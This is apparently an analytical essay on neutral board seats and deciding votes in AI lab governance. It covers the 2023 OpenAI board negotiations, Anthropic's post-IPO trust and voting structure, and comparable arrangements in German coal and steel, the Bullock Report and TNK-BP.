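The directors' own threat was to stay on and let OpenAI fall apart. When executives told them that this would betray the mission, Toner replied, by Sutskever's account, that it would be consistent with the mission. She later defended the idea in public. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but his answer at that point was "definitely" no. His unwillingness to carry out the threat weakened it, since he was one of the four directors making it.

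According to Toner, an OpenAI lawyer also warned her that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she didn't resign immediately. That advice looks doubtful, because a nonprofit's directors serve its mission and not simply its survival, though a director who is right about her duties can still lose the support of the company's staff. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk as a paid expert, said a nonprofit board may properly fire a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

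When two sides must agree on a director, the side that can better tolerate an empty seat has the advantage. Altman's side had this advantage in negotiating the whole OpenAI board. If the talks had failed, Altman and many of his colleagues would have continued their work at Microsoft, where no body responsible for the mission had any say. The directors would have kept control of a nonprofit with few people left in it, so almost any new board with some independence from Altman was a better outcome for them.

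Altman's side also had something to lose, which is probably why the directors won any concessions. Altman texted Microsoft's executives that he wanted "to save this". Nadella testified that hiring the team was not his "preferred thing", and Microsoft had estimated that absorbing it would cost roughly $25 billion.

### How a board of three emerged

The first plan was worse for the existing directors than the final deal. On Sunday, senior executives wanted the whole board to resign, and the proposed replacement included Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and someone from Microsoft, according to Fortune (2023). By Tuesday the negotiators were discussing a five-seat board. Altman told Nadella that Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, was confirmed and that the other places were "still up in air".

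Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, helped Altman in the talks. D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley negotiated together, according to Today in the Markets, and won promises of an independent investigation of the crisis and a new board without Altman. Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive they had appointed, also played a key part.

Late that night OpenAI announced an agreement in principle on a "new initial board" with Taylor as chair, alongside Summers and D'Angelo. Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, and Microsoft got none. Nadella has said that Microsoft didn't want a seat, but on Monday he had told Bloomberg that it "would definitely want some governance changes", as Fortune (2023) reported.

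The outgoing directors most clearly rejected Altman, and D'Angelo was the only member of the old board who stayed. It is much less clear whom else they insisted on or turned down. Press reports of the trial name several people Microsoft's executives rejected but give no similar list for the directors.

Toner testified that OpenAI "technically" had a say in who joined the board, and Taylor testified that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one. Taylor and Summers wrote in 2024 that the former board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. They agree on who made the appointments, but their accounts don't establish who first suggested the names or how freely the outgoing directors could have rejected them.

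### The texts with Microsoft

On November 21, Altman discussed possible directors in a text thread with Nadella, Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott and its president Brad Smith. The court first released the thread with most of the names blacked out. The unredacted version came out during Nadella's testimony in May 2026, and GeekWire published many of the names. The table lists some of the people they discussed.

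| Person | Background | What Microsoft's executives wrote | Joined the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene | Former head of Google Cloud | Scott gave a "strong, strong no" | No |
| Bing Gordon | Longtime Amazon director | Scott suggested him; Nadella noted the Amazon tie | No |
| Belinda Johnson | Former operating chief of Airbnb | Scott called her "great" | No |
| Leslie Kilgore | Former Netflix marketing chief | Smith suggested her; Scott agreed | No |
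| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | March 2024 |
| Larry Summers | Former Treasury secretary | Smith called him "too risky" | November 2023 |

Nadella testified that he objected to Greene and Bing Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's AI competitors. Investors ordinarily worry about such ties, since a director with friends at Google or Amazon might share secrets or favor a different supplier. A mission body had no obvious reason to object to them, and a director close to Amazon might even have helped OpenAI depend less on Microsoft.

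The executives did not apply the same test to ties with Microsoft. Kilgore had sat on the board of LinkedIn, which Microsoft later bought, and Scott also suggested LinkedIn's former chief executive, Jeff Weiner. Neither tie is necessarily disqualifying. But screening a long enough list of candidates for links to Microsoft's rivals, and not for links to Microsoft, will produce directors who suit Microsoft.

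Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested for the board had a background in safety. Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem, and that he wanted a board with "the right sort of maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up." This answer is reasonable if one accepts his view that inexperienced directors had handled a dismissal badly. Sutskever partly agreed, and Toner had said that the firing wasn't about safety. But whatever had caused the crisis, the new directors would oversee a lab whose nonprofit purpose depended on safety.

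Altman then put the three-person slate to the group. Smith was worried: "Your future would be decided by Larry". He considered Summers smart "but so mercurial". Altman replied that he would accept the slate, saying "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked whether the others could live with it. Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night, and Altman gave him the number.

That exchange is the best evidence of how neutral the board was. D'Angelo had voted to fire Altman. Taylor had been in line for a seat since Sunday, when Altman's allies were pressing the old board to resign, though this doesn't prove that he would side with them. With three directors, Summers would settle any dispute between the other two. Smith evidently saw Summers as the swing vote and was nervous about him, and the directors who had fired Altman appointed Summers. Of the three, Summers came closest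 to holding a neutral seat.

Nadella also testified that Altman and other insiders had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions, according to GeekWire. He was legally right, because Microsoft had no power to appoint directors. Microsoft put forward 13 or 14 candidates, and OpenAI initially chose none of them, The American Bazaar reports. But Microsoft had job offers open to OpenAI's staff while the directors were choosing a board. Nadella's suggestions were harder to ignore because he could make the mass resignation happen.

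### What the new board did

The new directors had promised an investigation, which Taylor was to handle. An outside law firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. In March 2024 Taylor announced that the board had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders, and Altman regained his board seat (Fortune, 2024).

Altman returned to the board after three and a half months. The outgoing directors may have agreed only to keep him off the first board, in which case nobody broke a promise. But once Toner and McCauley had left, they had no way to enforce the term they had bargained for. D'Angelo had voted to fire him, yet was on the board that unanimously concluded in Altman's favor. It is unclear whether the review changed D'Angelo's mind or he had decided that removing Altman again was hopeless.

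New appointments came at the same time. Desmond-Hellmann joined in March 2024, four months after Nadella had suggested her. By May 2026 the nonprofit's board had eight members. Besides Taylor, D'Angelo, Altman and Desmond-Hellmann, they were:

- Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee
- Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general
- Adebayo Ogunlesi, chairman of the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners
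- Nicole Seligman, a former president of Sony Corporation of America

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors concerned her because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. Her concern fits the first three directors better than the later board, which includes Kolter. She also described how OpenAI dissolved two safety teams, including her own, but those were decisions inside the company, and her testimony doesn't establish what the directors did about them.

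The largest decision was the restructuring completed on October 28, 2025, which turned OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took a 26% stake and Microsoft took 27%. Taylor testified that the nonprofit's board still controls the corporation despite its minority stake.

One change weakened the nonprofit directly. Under the earlier terms, its board could have cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence. An independent panel must now make that declaration, and Microsoft's rights to the technology run through 2032 regardless. A mission bloc would be reluctant to give up that power. A charter clause does protect the mission by requiring directors to consider nothing else on safety questions, though two state attorneys general had a large part in that.

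Schizer criticized the restructuring, saying the nonprofit had given up significant value without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer answered that the nonprofit's stake is worth about $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of the mission it couldn't afford. Schizer replied that the nonprofit could have had more.

Summers left the board the next month, after the release of his correspondence with the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. He had been a director during the investigation, Altman's return and the restructuring.

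### Did the seats tilt?

The board's neutrality is open to suspicion because Altman, whose conduct it would investigate, helped choose its members and consulted Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, about them. The board then cleared him, gave him a seat, appointed someone Microsoft had suggested and approved a restructuring that lifted the limits on Microsoft's returns. GeekWire described Microsoft's role as "something closer to a shadow veto". Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told reporters that Microsoft was "essentially choosing" the nonprofit's board.

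Toberoff's version overstates the outside influence on the board. Of the seven people who served with Altman in May 2026, only Taylor, D'Angelo and Desmond-Hellmann appear among the names GeekWire reported from the texts. Summers joined the board even though Microsoft's president objected to him. The strongest evidence of outside influence is that the executives kept some candidates off the board, but nobody can say how Greene or Bing Gordon would have voted.

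The later decisions are also weaker evidence of a tilt than they seem, because a neutral board might have made them too. Suppose a tilted board would have backed Altman 95% of the time. A neutral one might have done so only 40% of the time in ordinary conditions, but perhaps 80% of the time after 700 employees had threatened to leave. Someone who initially put the probability of a tilt at 50% would then raise it to 70% in the ordinary case but only to 54% in the actual one. These figures are guesses, but a board's choice is weaker evidence about its members when any board would have been under strong pressure to make it.

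Microsoft could also influence the restructuring without friendly directors. Its 2019 investment had given it approval rights over major decisions, and a Microsoft executive testified that these covered the conversion. A financing led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on completing the conversion by the end of the year. Even fully independent directors would have faced Microsoft's veto and the financing deadline.

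A partial comparison with the old board does not favor that board. Schizer made the same complaint about the January 2023 deal, in which Microsoft invested $10 billion when Toner and McCauley were already directors. By his account, the terms set aside $92 billion for Microsoft and about $6 billion for the nonprofit before the nonprofit received any remaining profits. If the nonprofit was getting a poor bargain, that began before anyone contacted Microsoft about board seats.

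Some outcomes after 2023 also went against Microsoft. In the restructuring it lost its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud business, although OpenAI committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud. Six days later OpenAI signed a $38 billion deal with Amazon, the company whose former director Nadella had objected to. These deals are evidence against the view that Microsoft in particular had captured the board.

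The board more plausibly leaned toward growth and Altman than toward Microsoft. That would explain the choice of experienced business people, Altman's quick return to the board and the willingness to trade old powers for new capital. But the same choices would also have suited directors who sincerely believed that the mission needed money, as Taylor testified that he did. Without votes or minutes from the disputed decisions, the two explanations are very hard to tell apart.

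The trial of Musk's lawsuit did not settle whether the board was neutral. On May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, and they did not decide whether anyone had betrayed the mission. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she also dismissed the claim against Microsoft and that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

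They had also heard little about the new board's most important decision, the 2025 restructuring. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that the judge limited questions about it because it happened after Musk had sued. The trial produced much better evidence on how the board seats were filled than on what the directors did once appointed.

### A one-off settlement

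The OpenAI arrangement differed from a standing neutral seat in ways that mattered within months. In the model startup contract, the founders and the investors both remain after they choose the neutral director, and neither can remove her alone. At OpenAI, three of the four directors who had fired Altman left as part of the deal. Of the people who had bargained for an independent board, only D'Angelo still had standing to complain about it, and he had one vote of three.

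The bargaining also covered every seat at once, in five days, with the company close to collapse. Parties who set up a neutral seat in advance don't yet know which disputes will arise or who will be desperate when they do, but in November 2023 everyone knew that the first big question would be Altman's conduct. Both sides therefore judged each candidate partly by how that person was likely to rule on it, which is why Smith worried about Summers.

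The swing vote then lost much of its power as the board grew. If each of the other directors were equally likely to vote either way, one vote would be decisive half the time on a board of three, but only about 27% of the time on a board of eight that needs five votes. Startups usually dilute the neutral seat in funding rounds, whereas OpenAI's directors could dilute it by appointing more directors.

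A better contract would have fixed some of this, for example by requiring the consent of someone outside the board before Altman returned or new directors joined. But it could not have stopped 700 people from resigning, and even a neutral director with perfect job security would have had to decide whether to risk that.

The agreement, as OpenAI announced it, also had no rule for replacing the three directors. When Summers resigned, nobody outside the board had a right to approve his successor, and rival sides did not have to agree on one.

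## Who holds the deciding vote on AI labs' boards now?

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a mission body that chooses most or all of the company's directors, so neither relies on a neutral seat as startups do. On paper, the mission side has the votes to win any dispute. But at Anthropic its majority is smaller than it looks, and at OpenAI many of the people who choose the directors are directors themselves.

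### Anthropic's seven seats

Anthropic went public in November 2026, which changed who elects its directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) summarizes the new rules from the final prospectus. The table shows them beside the list of directors that loops compiled on October 7.

| Seats | Directors on October 7 | Who elected them | Who fills the seats now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Dario Amodei (chief executive), Daniela Amodei (president) | Holders of common stock | General shareholder vote |
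| 1 | Yasmin Razavi | Investors holding preferred stock | General shareholder vote |
| 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one seat empty | The trust | The trust |

Anthropic's seven co-founders control the company's general vote. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share, held by a company the co-founders own. The share has no claim on profits but always carries 50.1% of the general vote, so the founders can fill all three seats elected by that vote even if every other shareholder objects.

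If a majority of the co-founders can't agree on how to vote that share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Ordinary shareholders would then choose three directors. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven co-founders as members for 90 days.

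Anthropic's investors no longer have the one board seat reserved for them. When the company set up the trust in 2023, it also created a seat for investors so that their views would be "directly represented on the board into the future". Shareholders with a general vote now fill that seat too. An investor can still sit on the board, but only if the founders want one there. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but both hold Class N shares, which have no vote on general matters.

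This is the opposite of the pattern in the startup evidence, where companies that need enormous sums usually move toward investor control. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its public offering and a private share sale that closed at the same time. Investors probably wanted the shares badly enough that the company didn't have to offer board seats with them.

Some investors instead have leverage outside the boardroom. Zinner notes that five of the seven buyers in the private sale already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity. Suppliers' contracts set when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. No director's vote could cancel these rights, though nothing suggests that a supplier has used them to press Anthropic on policy.

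The founders' voting power also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from the usual requirement that most directors be independent. Any outside directors will come mainly from the trust.

### A majority with no vote to spare

With all seven directors voting, a motion needs four votes, and the trust elects exactly four directors. Those four win every dispute if they vote together, but lose if one of them joins the three directors the trust did not elect. The swing vote therefore belongs to whichever member of the mission bloc finds the other side's case most persuasive.

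The power of the four trust-elected directors depends heavily on whether they vote together. If they vote as a bloc, they have all the voting power, a score of 1 on the Shapley-Shubik index. If they vote separately while the other three directors vote together, those three have a combined 0.60 and each trust-elected director has 0.10.

The second case may well be closer to reality. The founders' votes fill the other three seats, and a brother and sister who co-founded the company have held two of them. The trust's directors include a co-founder of Netflix, a former White House official and the head of a drug company. These directors have no obvious reason to think alike about AI, and the law requires them to use their own judgment in balancing profit and mission rather than follow the trustees' instructions.

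A swing voter of this kind is still safer for the mission than a neutral director in one respect. The trust can generally remove the directors it elects, and the founders can't, so a trust-elected director who keeps siding with the founders could lose the seat. Under the model startup contract, neither side acting alone can remove a neutral director.

If a director votes to release a dangerous system, though, the trustees can only replace the director afterwards and can't recall the system. They must also find out how the director voted and why, and they rely on the company for much of their information.

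One of the trust's four seats may be closer to neutral than the others. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that the charter proposed for the offering puts additional approval requirements on one trust seat. If the founders or the rest of the board hold that approval power, they could refuse the trust's choice. The trust's formal majority would then depend on a director both sides had accepted, who would break ties between three directors on each side. If the approval power belongs to someone with no stake in the founders' disputes with the trust, the requirement matters much less.

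### The chief executive's extra vote

The trust has been slow to use its right to elect directors, so it has had fewer on the board than the rules allow. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier charter, shows that the trust could elect two of five directors from July 2024 and three from that November. Trust-elected directors first made up a majority in 2026, when Narasimhan joined, according to Anthropic. Jay Kreps, another trust-elected director, resigned that May, and his seat was still empty on October 7. For more than four months, while the company prepared to go public, the board had three trust-elected directors and three others.

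Anthropic's March 2025 charter gave each director one vote. If the board tied and the chief executive was a director, he got a second vote to break the tie, except on matters where he had a conflict of interest. loops found the same rule in the September 2026 charter, the last before the offering.

The table assumes that the trust's directors vote together, except in the last row, and that the other three do too.

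| Situation | Trust's directors propose a motion | The other three propose a motion |
|---|---|---|
| All seven seats filled | Passes | Fails |
| One trust seat empty, no extra vote | Fails | Fails |
| One trust seat empty, chief executive has an extra vote | Fails | Passes |
| One trust seat empty, chief executive has a conflict | Fails | Fails |
| All seats filled, one trust-elected director switches sides | Fails | Passes |

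With a seat empty, the trust's directors can't pass anything the other three oppose, whatever the rule on ties. An extra vote to break ties would let the other three pass what they like, but without it each side can only block the other.

The exception for conflicts would presumably cover a vote on dismissing the chief executive, but it takes away only his second vote. He could still use his first to oppose the motion, and a three-three tie would keep him in the job.

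A neutral director and a chief executive with an extra vote can both break deadlocks, but the chief executive is usually a party to the dispute. If he and two colleagues on a six-member board want to release a model early, his extra vote breaks a three-to-three tie in their favor. With a neutral director in a seventh seat, the three would have to convince someone the trust had accepted.

One argument for the extra vote is that a company with an empty seat still has to approve budgets. Another is that the trust can usually end the problem by naming a director, except perhaps for the seat with the extra approval requirement. With a neutral seat, either side can prolong a vacancy by refusing every candidate.

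It isn't clear whether the extra vote survived the public offering. It didn't depend on any class of investors, so the offering wouldn't have ended it automatically, but companies often rewrite such clauses when they go public. If it did survive, a trust-elected director sitting out a vote because of a conflict of interest could have the same effect as an empty seat.

### The investor director's consent

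The March 2025 charter also gave the investors' director unusual weight. Approval of matters listed in a separate, unpublished agreement could require either that director's vote or the votes of at least 61% of the directors then serving.

Three directors out of five is 60%, and four out of seven is 57%, so the trust's directors could never reach 61% by themselves. On matters that required 61%, they needed one more vote, from either the investors' director or one of the Amodeis. The unpublished list of these matters may have included dismissing the chief executive, since venture investors often want a say in that.

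By September 2026 the clause was gone from the charter, as loops noticed. The investors' director kept a narrower power, since certain new stock issues would trigger protections for existing investors unless that director approved them. The unpublished agreement may still have contained further rights.

The old consent right applied only as long as preferred investors could elect a director. That condition no longer holds, because the general vote now fills every seat that the trust doesn't. A supplier or large investor could have negotiated a similar right in a private contract, but it would no longer come with a dedicated board seat.

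### Who controls the trust

If a director the trust chose holds the deciding vote, the trustees' own votes matter too. The trust has five seats, one of which was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Four trustees can tie two-two, and a tie over a new director would presumably leave the board seat empty.

Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other trustees are former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Shah is the only one of the five original trustees still serving. Anthropic's board chose those five in 2023.

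Existing trustees now choose new ones by majority vote for one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit. According to Morley and colleagues, they must notify a board committee in advance and consult the directors and chief executive, but nobody outside the trust has a veto. This protects the trust from investors, but it also lets a few like-minded people keep choosing successors who agree with them. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor, who called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

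Mowshowitz doubts that the trustees have the right expertise, writing that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". He reads the October filing to mean that the founders will largely run the company while enough of them remain, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the co-founders hold Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters.

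Under the earlier charter, changing the trust's powers required very large shareholder majorities and at least 75% of the board. On a seven-person board, that is six directors, so at least three of the trust's four would have had to agree. If the current charter lets founders and employees change those powers without the trust's directors, the trust keeps its majority only as long as the founders and employees allow it.

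Anthropic published the trust agreement with its registration statement, which answers a complaint loops made weeks earlier. Sharma reports that outside shareholders can sue to enforce the agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year and keep that stake throughout the case. Amazon and Google each own more than 10% of the company, but their shares have no general votes, so they apparently wouldn't qualify. The trustees, the company and the founders' company can enforce the agreement without meeting that threshold.

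### OpenAI's foundation chooses everyone

OpenAI has a simpler appointment rule, under which the OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove all of the commercial company's directors. Investors elect none of them, and the rule doesn't require their consent to any appointment. An investor could still have privately negotiated a say, as Microsoft did with its earlier approval rights over major decisions. But the foundation doesn't need a neutral director to break ties with investors' directors, because investors have no seats of their own.

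Someone on the foundation's own board therefore holds the deciding vote. The board had eight members in May 2026, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined in September. If nobody has left, it has nine members and a motion needs five votes to pass.

Many of those members also sit on the company's board. Altman is one of them, so he belongs to the body that can dismiss him. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, are meant to have no financial stake in the company. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people in this double role "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". They could also have to judge a dispute between the foundation and the company while being a party to it.

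OpenAI has tried to reduce the overlap between its foundation and company boards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Christiano may attend the company's board as an observer but can't vote there. He can hear what the company's directors hear, which neutral directors usually can't, but he has to persuade others to act on it. On the nine-person foundation board, he and Kolter would still need three more votes for a majority.

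### Decisions that never reach the board

A deciding vote on the board matters little for decisions the board doesn't make. At OpenAI, an internal group assesses a model's risks, then Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The foundation's safety committee does not have to approve each release, but it can stop one even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

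Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, normally make the final judgment on whether its risk assessments and release plans are adequate. But according to Sharma, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other companies' models already create.

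That exception fixes the main weakness in the four-three count. A single trust-elected director who sided with the founders could give them a majority on the board, but the trustees would still have to approve. Ordinary releases don't need the trustees' approval, and Frazier told Stokel-Walker he hadn't seen any explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board, so a neutral director might never vote on them.

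### What a neutral seat would change

Whether a neutral seat would help Anthropic's mission depends mostly on whose seat it replaces. Suppose each trust-elected director votes for the trust's side in a dispute 90% of the time, a neutral director votes for each side half the time, and these directors decide independently. Suppose the remaining directors always vote against the trust's side.

| Board | Chance the trust's side passes its own motion | Chance it blocks the other side's motion |
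|---|---|---|
| Today: 4 trust, 3 others | 66% | 66% |
| Neutral director replaces one of the trust's four | 36% | 36% |
| Neutral director replaces one of the other three | 80% | 80% |
| Neutral director takes a new eighth seat | 33% | 80% |
| New eighth seat, and the chief executive breaks ties | 33% | 33% |

The same outsider would nearly halve the trust's chance of winning if given one seat but raise it by 14 percentage points if given another. An eighth seat would help the trust's side block proposals but not pass them, and the chief executive's extra vote would remove even that benefit.

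The founders could create the useful version of a jointly chosen seat without giving up much. Their company could promise to use its 50.1% of the general vote to elect one director whom both the founders and the trust accept, and the founders would still choose the other two. They would have little reason to offer this unless they expected to need the trust's cooperation on something else. The trust should refuse any proposal that turns one of its own seats into a neutral one, however distinguished the candidate.

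At OpenAI, a neutral director on the company's board would have no real security, because the foundation could remove her. If the foundation gave up that power, it would give investors a say over a board they can't now elect. That looks like a bad trade for the mission unless the foundation got something substantial in return.

A jointly chosen member would do more good on the foundation's board, where the dispute would be between people who also run the company and people who don't. Those who don't run the company would need a real say in choosing that member. Requiring most of the foundation's directors to stay off the company's board would probably help even more, and the foundation could do it without asking investors.

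A jointly chosen independent director adds least where a founder can already outvote the rest of the board. According to press reports in 2025, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had more voting power on the board of her new lab, Thinking Machines, than all the other directors combined. On such a board, the other directors, including any jointly chosen one, can only advise, argue or resign.

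## How have neutral board members fared outside AI?

Neutral members have a mixed record on boards whose two sides disagreed about the organisation's purpose or who should control it. Germany's coal and steel companies have had neutral members since 1951. At TNK-BP, a Russian oil company half owned by BP, two of the three independent directors resigned after almost three years, and the board could decide very little for the next eleven months.

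Well-documented cases of jointly chosen directors holding the deciding vote are scarce. Britain's Bullock Report proposed jointly chosen directors in 1977, but the government never created the seats. Ben & Jerry's has directors who protect its social mission and has no neutral director between them and the owner. American benefit funds that unions and employers run together can call in a neutral umpire, but only to settle a single dispute.

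### The eleventh member in German coal and steel

Large German companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the managers. In coal and steel companies with more than 1,000 employees, shareholders and employees hold equal numbers of seats on the supervisory board, and one additional member belongs to neither side.

The *Act on the Co-determination of Employees in the Supervisory and Management Boards* (Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection, 1951) gives the standard board eleven seats. Shareholders and employees each have four representatives and one "other member". These two other members and the eleventh member can't work for the company, hold a significant economic interest in it, or have represented a union or employers' association in the past year. An AI lab that paid its neutral director in shares would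 probably break the rule on economic interest.

A union account from 1951, which German History in Documents and Images reproduces, calls this person the "hotly contested eleventh man". The German parliament's research service, in Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Grundzüge der Unternehmensmitbestimmung in Deutschland* (2026), explains that both sides must agree on the eleventh member, who has the deciding vote in a tie. The Act sets out what happens if they can't agree:

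1. The other ten members nominate someone by a majority of all their votes, including at least three votes from each side.
2. The body that elects the board, normally the shareholders' meeting, votes on the nominee.
3. If either step fails, each side picks two members of a conciliation committee, which has a month to put forward three names. The shareholders must elect one of the three unless they have important reasons to refuse them all.
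4. The committee can ask a regional court to review a refusal. If the court finds it unjustified, the shareholders must elect one of the three. If the court upholds it, the committee puts forward three more names.
5. If the court upholds a second refusal, or the committee proposes nobody, the shareholders choose the eleventh member themselves.

This procedure should always fill the seat, but the last step favors shareholders, which gives them a reason to hold out for it. The Act stops committee members from blocking the process by staying away without a good excuse, since the others can carry on as long as two are present. It has no obvious remedy if shareholder members attend and reject every name. Shareholders may have been reluctant to try this because they would have to work with the same employees and unions afterwards.

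The board can still make decisions when the eleventh seat is empty, because it needs only six members for a valid decision. Neither side's five members can act alone, but they can with the neutral member present, so the other side can't prevent a decision by staying away.

Only a court can dismiss the eleventh member. Any three members of the supervisory board can apply for the dismissal, but they must show good cause. This protects the neutral member more than the model startup contract does, which lets founders and investors dismiss their neutral director for any reason if they agree. The Act leaves the eleventh member's term to general company law.

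It is unclear how often the eleventh vote has decided anything. *Coal and Steel*, an undated set of teaching slides from Le Moyne College, offers the most direct evidence, stating that these boards rarely vote and that nearly all their decisions are unanimous. The slides give no count, so they are weak evidence for a claim about dozens of companies over decades.

Even if the claim is right, it has several possible explanations. Both sides may have moved to the neutral member's position before the vote, as in Broughman's model. The votes would look the same if shareholders and unions settled their differences privately for reasons unrelated to the neutral member, or if they seldom disagreed on board matters.

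In 1976, German legislators extended equal numbers of seats for each side to companies with more than 2,000 employees in other industries, but left out the neutral eleventh member. Instead, the shareholders' representatives elect the chair, who gets two votes in a second ballot after a tie, according to Eurofound, the European Union's research agency for working life. About 640 companies come under the 1976 law, and only about 30 have the neutral member.

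Germany's employers' federation, the BDA, would not regret losing the neutral seat on coal and steel boards. In *70 years of co-determination in the coal and steel industry*, it puts "neutral" in quotation marks and argues that only the exceptional situation after the Second World War, when the industry faced dismantling, can explain the arrangement. Shareholders at the time had a strong reason to share control of their factories because they feared losing them.

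The Le Moyne slides note that some owners have tried to escape the law through mergers or by moving work into subsidiaries. The Act slows this down by keeping a company under the law until it has failed to meet the conditions, such as having enough employees, for six financial years in a row. The startup contract, by contrast, lapses as soon as the company goes public.

### Bullock's 2x + y

Britain's Labour government decided that employees should sit on company boards, and in 1975 it set up a committee to work out how. The Oxford historian Alan Bullock chaired the committee, which included company directors, union leaders and academics.

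In Hansard (1977), the official record of Parliament, the trade secretary summarised the majority's plan. In a company with at least 2,000 employees, a recognised union could ask for seats on the board. The whole workforce would vote on the request, which would need the support of at least a third of them. Employees and shareholders would then have equal numbers of directors, who would together choose a smaller third group.

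David Lea, a union official on the committee, contributed the formula "2x + y", according to History & Policy's *Democracy in the workplace* (2010), a report of a seminar at which he spoke. Each side had x directors, and the two sides jointly chose y more, who were meant to break deadlocks and bring a wider view of company policy.

According to The Spectator (1977), the number of y directors had to be odd, greater than one and less than a third of the board. The smallest board that fits has four directors on each side and three y directors in the middle. Google's plan for DeepMind, with three directors in each group, would have narrowly failed this test because the middle group would have been exactly a third of the board.

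The plan failed mainly because of opposition to the x directors. Three of the ten committee members signed a minority report. They wanted companies to develop participation at lower levels first and, if employees had to have seats, to put them on a separate supervisory board. The Conservative spokesman, John Nott, told Parliament that the majority's proposals were "unrealistic and destructive". The employers' federation, the CBI, also opposed them.

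The unions were also divided. While the committee was still at work, three of the four largest unions in private industry opposed worker directors, according to Commercial Motor, a trade magazine. Lea recalled opposition from both the left and the right of the movement. Many union leaders were strong in pay bargaining and didn't want to share responsibility for decisions they might later have to fight.

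In 1978 the government proposed a weaker version that would initially give employees up to a third of the seats. By then its wider bargain with the unions, which traded pay restraint for new workers' rights, was breaking down. The Conservatives won the 1979 election. Lea thought the government shelved the report because the unions could not agree to back it.

A few critics objected to the neutral directors. The Spectator expected them to become a new class of "sinecurists and placeholders", a reasonable worry about people whose votes matter only when the other two groups disagree. But the stronger lesson for AI labs is that a neutral seat depends on each side accepting the other's presence on the board. In Britain, many employers and many unions did not want employee directors there at all.

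### Three independents at TNK-BP

In January 2009 the oil company TNK-BP filled a board with a structure that Bullock's formula allows. BP owned half of TNK-BP, which was Russia's third-largest oil company. The other half belonged to AAR, a consortium of billionaires' companies including Mikhail Fridman's Alfa Group. According to the Polish research institute OSW (2012), BP wanted to concentrate on Russia while its partners wanted to expand abroad.

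An evenly split board could not settle that argument. AAR's chief executive, Stan Polovets, said in 2008 that the owners had "no mechanism to overcome the deadlock", The Moscow Times reported. The owners agreed that September to add three directors independent of both sides, according to BP (2008).

The new board had four directors from BP, four from AAR and three independents. BP (2009) named the independents as Gerhard Schröder, the former German chancellor; James Leng, who was about to become chairman of the mining company Rio Tinto; and Alexander Shokhin, who led Russia's main business lobby. Both owners agreed to all three, but each owner had nominated one, and only the third had no affiliation with either side, according to a Reuters report in The Moscow Times (2012). If the two nominees sided with the owners who nominated them, the third independent would have held the deciding vote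 between two groups of five, as in a German steel company.

BP's side had doubts from the start. In a leaked 2008 American embassy cable, published in Scoop's *Cablegate*, one of the embassy's contacts predicted that the independents would probably favor AAR. He thought BP was giving up its main protection, the even split. Another contact answered that the agreement provided for arbitration to ensure the new directors were independent.

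The main test came in 2011, after BP agreed to swap shares with Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, and explore the Arctic with it. The TNK-BP board had the right to review BP's other activities in Russia. Shokhin told reporters that "the vote will depend on the independent directors", who planned to meet beforehand and agree on a common position, according to The Moscow Times' *Schröder, Shokhin, Leng Set to Rule on BP-Rosneft*.

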